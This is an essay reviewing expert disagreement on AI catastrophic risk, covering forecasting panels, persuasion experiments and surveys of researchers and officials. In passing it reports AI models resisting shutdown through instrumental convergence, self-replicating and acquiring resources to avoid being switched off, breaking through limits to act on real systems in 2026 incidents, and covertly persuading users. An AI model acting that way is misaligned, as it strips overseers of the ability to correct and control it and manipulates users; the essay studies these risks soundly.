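The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel a narrower question: how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040? The answer will depend on classifications by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company that grades countries' political systems. It now classes two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian, the lowest of its four categories.

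The median expert and superforecaster expected the number of large authoritarian countries to stay about the same. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance of at least four such countries and a 5% chance of at least five. Reaching four would mean that two of today's eight large democracies had become authoritarian. Forecasters who expected higher numbers argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

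The same panel's median probability for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 5%, also assuming rapid progress. Political damage on this scale therefore looks about five times as likely, and within a shorter period. However, the backsliding question, unlike the catastrophe question, doesn't require AI to be the cause, so some of the 25% would presumably remain even if AI progress were slow.

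Forecasters also had to judge politics, where even the current trend is disputed. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) found that scores had stabilised after eight years of decline, with the United States a glaring exception. The V-Dem Institute's annual report, summarised in the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies* (2026), found nearly a quarter of countries backsliding in 2025, including Italy, the UK and the US. The two reports could both be right, because a country can become less democratic for years without becoming authoritarian. A forecaster who gave a high estimate may have been thinking more about current American politics than about AI.

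### What experiments on persuasion found

Researchers can test at least one part of this argument, whether AI can change people's political views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and giving it better instructions did so by up to 27%. Both had a larger effect than tailoring arguments to the individual. The same methods also made the models' claims less accurate, which supports the worry about shared knowledge.

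AI is also more persuasive than very skilled humans in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further. In a later round, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words, so the advantage seems to come from how much information AI supplies and how quickly. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

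People in all these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which somebody would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it, at least ten times a week during the main phase. For eight weeks, one group's version looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

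| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so the lack of opportunities explains only part of the difference. The rest may come from how briefly the chatbot argued, and from the timing, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards.

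A shift of one point could decide a close vote, but the margin of error runs from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and regulators and customers would be more likely to notice that. In May 2025, for example, people soon noticed when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. The experiment is much less reassuring about a government that already controls the news, or one that uses AI to find dissidents without needing to persuade them.

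### AI as a normal technology

A chatbot that beats champion debaters but barely changes opinion in everyday use is an example of ability without much effect. The best-known general argument along these lines is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools that people controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

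Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, deciding to use them, and slowly reorganising work around them. A new model may appear within months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. They expect the large social and economic effects to take decades. In the meantime, more and more of people's work would consist of controlling AI.

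Adoption looks faster by some measures than by others. *AI as Normal Technology* cites an August 2024 study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown since, and Hackenburg and colleagues say hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week. Adoption can also be very fast among the people building the technology. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude heavily to write code.

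Supporters of the normal-technology view refuse to rank capabilities by catastrophic risk partly because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate probabilities. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) contrasts this lack of data with the loss records that insurers use.

The other argument is that a capability has no fixed level of danger. Suppose AI raises an attacker's chance of breaking into an unpatched computer from 20% to 60%, but also helps defenders cut the share of unpatched computers from 50% to 15%. An attack on a randomly chosen computer then succeeds 9% of the time, down from 10%, although a test of the model alone would suggest the danger had tripled.

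Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore fund research and resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take rapid progress more seriously in their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They announce a research organisation that will, among other things, measure how close AI is to improving itself. They expect capabilities to keep growing quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, but they still think AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. For instance, AI may discover drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote,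 though that may soon change.

If capable models will be available to almost anyone, keeping them from dangerous people can't be the main defence, whichever capability one fears most. This is perhaps the strongest argument against ranking capabilities by danger, because it holds even if AI is powerful and progress is fast.

The essay has fared less well in predicting that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that the essay's predictions about persuasion are failing. The debating results partly support the reply, but someone who changes their mind about a policy or gives money to a good cause isn't necessarily acting against their own interests.

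### When a single event outruns institutions

People who worry most about weapons or autonomy can accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about how slowly hospitals and offices adopt AI. Slow adoption protects society only from harms that require many users, and a single user may be enough to start an epidemic. Criminals don't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator before they use a new tool. *AI is not normal technology* singles out biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

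The essay also describes what its authors consider the median outcome. A catastrophe with a 5% chance would not be the median outcome, so their forecast could be right and the danger could still be large enough to justify expensive precautions.

The usual reply is that resilience works against sudden events too. DNA screening and stockpiles of protective equipment would help against attackers whether or not they use AI. But institutions have to build these defences beforehand, and they mostly learn from accidents. If a defence takes four years to build, the chance that the disaster comes first is about 4% at a yearly risk of 1%, and nearly 19% at a yearly risk of 5%. Much of the dispute is about the risk during that wait, so supporters of resilience can't entirely avoid relying on the probability estimates they distrust.

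Restricting the most capable models to a few licensed companies could make an engineered virus less likely, but it would also give those companies more power. Someone who fears entrenched power more than engineered viruses could therefore oppose the restriction, while someone with the opposite priority would support it.

The argument about power raises a similar problem for the normal-technology view. That view relies on courts, regulators and voters to keep AI under control, but a ruler with better surveillance would try to weaken them. Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reforms. If democratic institutions decay faster than anyone reforms them, slow adoption of AI by businesses won't help much.

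### Lives lost or lasting political damage

Whether these harms count as catastrophic depends on the definition. The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their panel treats certain kinds of political damage as equivalent to certain numbers of deaths:

| Level | Deaths | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | None | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1–99 | Systematic voter suppression, weakened democratic institutions |
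| Severe | Up to 1 million | Collapse of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

On the scale's democracy column, the misinformation that most AI researchers considered a substantial or extreme concern in 2023 would be a minor harm unless it led to something worse. If AI helped turn two large democracies authoritarian, the harm would be severe but might not be catastrophic. On the privacy column, however, a "total surveillance state" is catastrophic, apparently even in one country. Two panellists who expected the same regime could therefore choose different levels, depending on which column they had in mind.

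The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, excludes all of this unless the regime also kills hundreds of millions of people. Under that definition, power and persuasion matter only if they lead to war or some other mass killing, so weapons and loss of control will rank higher.

Suppose an engineered virus has a 1% chance of killing 20 million people, and an AI-assisted takeover of a large democracy has a 15% chance of happening and would kill 50,000. The virus causes far more expected deaths, 200,000 compared with 7,500. But anyone who thinks the lasting loss of that democracy is as bad as at least 1.3 million additional deaths should rank the takeover as the greater risk.

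The MIT panel's estimates also cover harm only up to 2030. If a ruler took power in 2029 and used AI to stay there for 40 years, the estimates would leave out nearly all the damage.

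## Whether field, employer and exposure to safety arguments explain the differences

Much of the case for ranking biological capabilities first comes from biosecurity specialists, much of the case for hacking comes from security agencies, and most of the case for loss of control comes from AI safety researchers. This might be because experts fear whatever they work on, or whatever it suits their employers for them to fear.

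Many experts instead attribute the disagreement to the other side not knowing enough. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Worried people often reply that most AI researchers have never studied the safety arguments. Surveys can test these explanations to some degree, though they mostly ask about overall risk and seldom about which capability matters most.

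### Academics, companies and other professions

Working for a company seems to make little difference to AI researchers' answers, since those in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment in the 2023 survey. The region where researchers took their first degree mattered more, with a median of 10% for those who studied in Asia and 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad.

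Senior researchers are only slightly less worried than respondents overall. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations. The share was 51% among people who had spent at least ten years in their current field and 48% among those who had spent at least twenty. These veterans may be less worried because they have watched earlier predictions fail, or because the most worried of their generation left for safety work.

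These gaps are no larger than those between surveys of the same profession. In a 2019 survey cited by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In Grace and colleagues' own 2022 survey of researchers from the same conferences, the median was 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared a wider range of professions in the first three waves of its LEAP panel, which included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It made 408 comparisons between pairs of professions on questions about AI progress and its effects, and 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, because the test wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time when none exists. A few of the differences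 could be real, but the comparisons overlap too much to tell.

The disagreement within professions was much larger. For example, a quarter of the experts predicted that AI-discovered drugs would make up at least half of the sales of newly approved drugs in the US in 2040, while another quarter predicted 10% or less.

With about 70 people in a group, the LEAP panel could easily have missed a modest difference between two professions. Only 20 of the industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the panel is weak evidence about those companies' staff. The questions covered subjects such as electricity use and self-driving cars, not catastrophic risk. Economists and computer scientists who agree about how quickly AI will spread could still disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

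### Safety leaders and national security professionals

People whose job is to prevent the worst outcomes give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

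National security professionals are harder to classify. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government service.

| Group | What they estimated | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 19 points wide |
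| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | 14–50% |
| National security professionals, 2026 | AI operates outside human control within ten years | 33% | 15–75% |
| National security professionals, 2026 | AI causes extinction within 50 years | Below 1% | Not reported |

National security professionals appear more alarmed than safety leaders in the third row but less alarmed than AI researchers in the fourth. On a question between those two extremes, 26% of the professionals gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050.

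Their answers about losing control clustered at both ends of the scale, possibly because they understood the phrase differently. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list several incidents from July and August 2026 in which AI models broke through limits set for them and acted on real systems. Someone who counts such an incident as AI operating outside human control should have given a very high probability, while someone who takes the phrase to mean a system that nobody can ever stop could reasonably have given a low one.

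The national security professionals also disagreed about what chance of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. The limit was below 1% for 35% of them and 5% or more for 26%. Of the 56 who gave both a limit and an estimate of the risk, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

Neither survey is representative of a whole profession. Most of the people invited to the summit had already decided that these risks were worth devoting a career to, and one critic guessed that the guests represented only about 30% of the thinking in the field. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and personal recommendations, and 85% of their respondents already worked on AI risks and opportunities. They warn that their sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue.

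Still, the safety leaders' estimates ran from 5% to 95%, although they work on the same problem and had access to the same discussion papers before the summit. Some of that range came from different interpretations of "disempowerment". One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and another didn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future. Expected timing seems to explain less. People who expected human-level AI sooner gave somewhat higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

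### What AI experts know about safety research

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether experts who know more about safety research are more worried. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study.

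Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Everyone: share agreeing | Safety researchers: mean | Academics: mean | Industry: mean |
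|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
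| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups nearly agree about self-preservation, but safety researchers differ much more from everyone else on whether people could switch off a badly behaved system. So the main dispute may be more about whether anyone could stop an advanced AI than about what it would try to do.

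Academics and industry staff gave similar answers throughout. Industry staff were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated, as one would expect if employers shape opinions, but they were also the least likely to say that safety work wastes time.

The safety researchers' averages deserve little weight. Nine percent of 111 is about ten people, and probably even fewer of them rated the statements, because each of their nine averages is a whole number of sevenths (1.86 is 13/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), as it would be if seven people answered. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that type of job accounts for about a fifth of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated, but only about 1% when the safety researchers are left out.

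### Whether unfamiliar means unconvinced

Field also asked how well participants knew several ideas from safety research. The most important is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, an AI that runs a port and an AI that proves theorems would each fail at its task if somebody switched it off, so both might resist shutdown even though nobody gave either of them the goal of surviving.

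In Field's detailed results, 21% of the experts knew this idea well or fairly well, another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard of it without knowing what it meant. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and possibly many more, although Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had.

Respondents were about as unfamiliar with other ideas. About 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that has become more capable than its supervisors), and 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem (the general difficulty of making AI pursue what people value).

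But many of the experts didn't know standard terms from their own field either. About 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a textbook statistical model. People can also accept an idea without knowing its technical name. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, but only 37% knew anything about instrumental convergence, so some expected such drives without knowing the theory.

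Field sees two outlooks in the answers. In the "controllable tool" outlook, future AI has no goals of its own, people can always turn it off and the risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" outlook, AI develops a drive to preserve itself, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People with the first outlook tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about safety research. But those with the second tended to know slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could reverse Field's explanation and argue that people worry because they don't understand how AI works.

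The two outlooks overlap more than their names suggest. Since 43% of respondents said catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Field's correlations show that certain beliefs tend to go together, but that would also happen if opinions varied continuously between two extremes, with most people somewhere in between.

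The link between knowledge and worry is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The seven safety researchers may account for most of this correlation. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-step familiarity scale, that would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among the others.

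A comparison about switching AI off holds up better. Of the roughly 25 people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, only about four (15%) agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The seven safety researchers' average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. Excluding them raises the share to roughly 22%, still about half the figure for the rest. Familiarity may therefore matter outside the safety field too, but a couple of different answers would change the result a lot.

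### The reading experiment

Correlations can't show whether learning about safety research makes people worry, so Field also ran a small experiment. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. Three of the texts warned about technology:

- an excerpt in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell summarises the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals
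- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that deals mostly with other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future

The fourth was a *WIRED* news article about preventing the misuse of AI. It mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and was used as the control.

Participants became slightly more worried after reading the texts, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and all the texts had similar effects. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

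Field thinks the result shows how firmly people hold their outlooks, but it may also reflect the small sample. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so it could easily have missed an average shift of a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Detecting a shift that small would probably take well over a hundred readers per text. The reading also took less than five minutes, and few people change their minds about the future of humanity that quickly. A fellowship or a year of reading might have a large effect.

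Some participants understood the argument and rejected it. One objected that the reading extrapolated naively from data points, and added that anyone who could predict the future that way would be rich from the stock market. Learning the name of the theory would be unlikely to change this person's mind. Such objections are a problem for Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

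### People who have thought about it more

The AI Impacts survey, which has a much larger sample, measured something similar. Respondents reported how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, on a scale from "very little" (they couldn't remember thinking about it) to "a great deal" (it had been a particular interest).

Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%. Both groups gave a median of 5% on the other question, which asked about an extremely bad outcome as one of five possibilities.

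The gap is far bigger in another table in the same paper, where 71% of those who had thought more put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The 71% must be a mistake, or describe a different group, because it would put the first group's median above 10% rather than at 9%. The medians of 9% and 5% are therefore safer to use.

Exposure to the arguments can't be the main reason AI researchers as a group give a 5% chance of disaster, since people who had barely considered the subject gave the same number. It might explain why those who have thought about it most give 9%, but that difference is small compared with the range of individual researchers' answers, from below 1% to well above 25%.

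However, the survey asked how much people had thought, not what they had read. Someone who has spent years arguing that extinction is absurd has also thought about it a lot. If half of the people who had thought a lot had studied the safety arguments and become more worried, and the other half had studied the rebuttals and become less worried, the median might hardly move even though the arguments had changed many minds.

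### Persuasion, self-selection or recruitment

Three processes could explain why people who know the safety arguments tend to be more worried. The arguments may persuade people, worried people may look for the arguments, or people who are both worried and familiar with the arguments may be more likely to answer surveys.

Uneven survey response can create a link between knowing the safety arguments and being worried where none exists. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers know the arguments well, and that 40% of both the informed and the uninformed are worried. If 30% of the informed researchers who are worried answer a survey, but only 10% of everyone else does, 108 people will respond. Among them, 67% of the informed will be worried but only 40% of the uninformed, even though knowing the arguments made no difference to how worried anyone was.

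Something similar could have happened in Field's survey. The consent form told people that the questions were about their familiarity with AI safety concepts, and Field acknowledges that those already interested may have been more likely to respond. Recruitment probably doesn't explain the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey, but it could explain part of the gap between 5% and 9% if, among people who had thought a lot about AI, those who were worried were more willing to take part than those who weren't.

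To test for a recruitment effect, Grace suggests paying some invitees much more than the usual $50. A large enough payment should bring in people who don't care about the subject. If informed and uninformed respondents then gave closer answers than in the ordinary sample, recruitment would explain part of the gap.

Finding out whether safety arguments persuade people or attract those who are already worried requires following the same people over time. If the arguments persuade, people's estimates should be ordinary before they first study the subject and rise afterwards, whereas if worried people seek out the arguments, their estimates should already be high when they start reading. A safety fellowship with more good applicants than places could test this by choosing among them at random and surveying both the accepted and the rejected a year later. Both groups would have been interested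 enough to apply, so any difference between them would have to come from the fellowship.

The closest thing to such evidence is a comparison of the whole profession's risk estimates in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. Between those dates, ChatGPT came out and two widely signed open letters warned about the dangers of AI, which must have exposed far more researchers to the arguments. If the arguments were very persuasive, researchers' estimates of the risk should have risen, but the median didn't change and the mean fell. However, seeing new AI systems may have reassured some researchers, and the 2023 survey reached a wider set of conferences.

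### What this leaves open about rankings

Nearly all of this evidence is about how worried people are overall. None of Field's nine statements mentions viruses or hacking. AI Impacts compares respondents by employer and by how much they had already thought about the subject, but neither comparison covers which scenario they think deserves most concern. Even a good explanation of how worried experts are might not explain why they rank the scenarios differently.

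The few results on rankings suggest that field matters more here. When national security professionals chose the top three AI threats to the United States, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, 51% included automated disinformation, and only 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI. At the safety summit, 73% wanted their community to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. They leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing AI systems from seizing power themselves, which is surprising because the group is known for its concern about that danger.

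But each group was answering a different question. Officials asked about threats to national security will naturally think of adversaries. The summit's guests were saying where extra money should go, so a danger could rank low because it already receives plenty of funding. One guest wanted to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because governments were likely to deal with it anyway, not because it was unlikely.

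Experts in the same field also disagree about their own subject. National security professionals who answered the questions about biological and chemical weapons accepted that AI can already design pathogens, but disagreed about whether this makes a real attack more likely. One argued that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen matters far more than designing it.

Greater exposure to safety arguments can also make people less worried about a particular danger. Safety and governance researchers have presumably read more of these arguments than almost anyone, yet most of those surveyed in 2020 doubted the scenario of a single hostile AI system more than they had when they entered the field.

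The MIT study does not show whether specialists rank the risks in their own field highest, because its experts rated the severity only of risks within their expertise. To test this, biologists, security specialists and safety researchers would all need to rate the same capabilities against the same threshold of harm. Field would explain much of the disagreement if biologists ranked viruses first and security specialists ranked hacking first, but very little if rankings were similarly mixed within all three groups.

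## What happens when experts debate or see new evidence

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of debate in the 2022 tournament hardly moved either side. Some readers blamed the format, suspecting that participants had lost interest or that the superforecasters had never heard a good case for worrying about AI. The organisers ran a second study partly to test these explanations.

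### Eight weeks of organised argument

The second study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants did this in April and May 2023. (The same researchers published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*, in 2025.)

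The organisers chose the two groups for their opposing views. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that funded the project, recommended many of them. Because the groups were selected this way, the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The selection also left out people with middling views, who might have been easier to persuade.

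Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its economic output below $1 trillion a year for a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Range at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
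| Concerned | 25% | 4–65% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but little of the change was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

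Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics were also assigned reading on the case for concern, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, in which each had to summarise the other's position.

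By the end, each group could list most of the other's main arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out that group's first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. Karger told 80,000 Hours that there was no evidence the groups would have agreed after 1,000 hours, though there is also no evidence that they wouldn't have. The 80 hours they spent is far more than most AI researchers have spent on the subject, so a lack of exposure to the arguments doesn't explain these sceptics' doubts.

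Such stubbornness may be common in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in similar projects, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### The search for a question that would settle it

The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and how high they would then consider the risk by 2100.

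Rosenberg and colleagues used the answers to work out how far apart two opponents could expect to be once they learned the answer:

expected gap = chance of yes × gap if yes + chance of no × gap if no

The best crux was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The table shows the estimates of the pair for whom this question had the median effect.

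| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk by 2100, before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The geometric mean of the pair's odds gives a 22.2% chance of yes. The expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and report a reduction of 5.35%, equivalent to 1.2 points. So learning the answer to the best question that 22 well-informed people found in two months would be expected to close about a twentieth of the gap.

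Even that small convergence comes from a no, which would reassure the concerned participant. A yes would push this pair further apart in percentage points. A yes matters much more when disagreement is measured by ratio. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% and the median concerned participant would stay at 25%, so the ratio between their estimates would fall from 250 to 25. The median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance.

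The other questions did less, and some would be expected to widen the gap:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, median sceptic | Chance, median concerned | Expected change in the median pair's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | −5.4% |
| Two major powers at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | −2.1% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | −2.0% |
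| Computing needed for a top result falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 15% | −1.4% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 25% | −0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | +10.3% |

The question in the last row pushes the two groups further apart because its answer would change only the concerned group's estimates. If those researchers became less worried, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Each group would learn most if people who already agree with it changed their minds. For sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would come to put the risk at 5% or more.

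A question about cyberattacks did not narrow the median pair's gap at all. An increase in AI-assisted hacking like the one security agencies reported in 2026 may therefore barely reduce disagreement about extinction, even if it settles a good deal about cybercrime.

Sceptics expected to learn so little partly for a mathematical reason. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The organisers also didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, which might move a sceptic much further than any one of them.

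People can also interpret the same event in opposite ways. Ten participants said they would see more danger if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, eight said they would see less, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign that AI powerful enough to be dangerous had arrived. Both groups of participants included people with each of these opinions.

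### Agreement about the long run

The groups were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in people's satisfaction with their lives.

| Period | Median sceptic | Median concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
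| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the periods don't add up to the last row.)

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the dispute is about timing. Both the concerned participants and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. Sceptics thought the last few tasks might take a long time to automate, that robots would lag behind, and that people might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

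Timing is only part of the explanation. At the end of the project, the two medians for extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 still differed by a factor of more than 160. For the wider set of outcomes, which includes disasters that leave survivors, they differed by a factor of less than five by 2100 and 1.3 over a thousand years. Measured by these factors, most of the agreement came from widening the set of outcomes rather than extending the period.

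The groups also disagreed about which route to extinction was the most likely by 2100:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median sceptic | Median concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.03% | 0.5% |

The two groups disagreed by far the most about the danger of AI acting against people on its own initiative. Their median estimates differed by a factor of 600 for intentional extinction by AI, compared with a factor of 17 for human misuse. The concerned group ranked misuse last, while the sceptics narrowly ranked it first. The sceptics also gave a slightly higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to people using AI in ways that cause a large fall in human well-being. Someone who doubts that AI will act against people on its own initiative will tend to rank biological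 or cyber misuse above that danger, even without thinking either kind of misuse especially likely.

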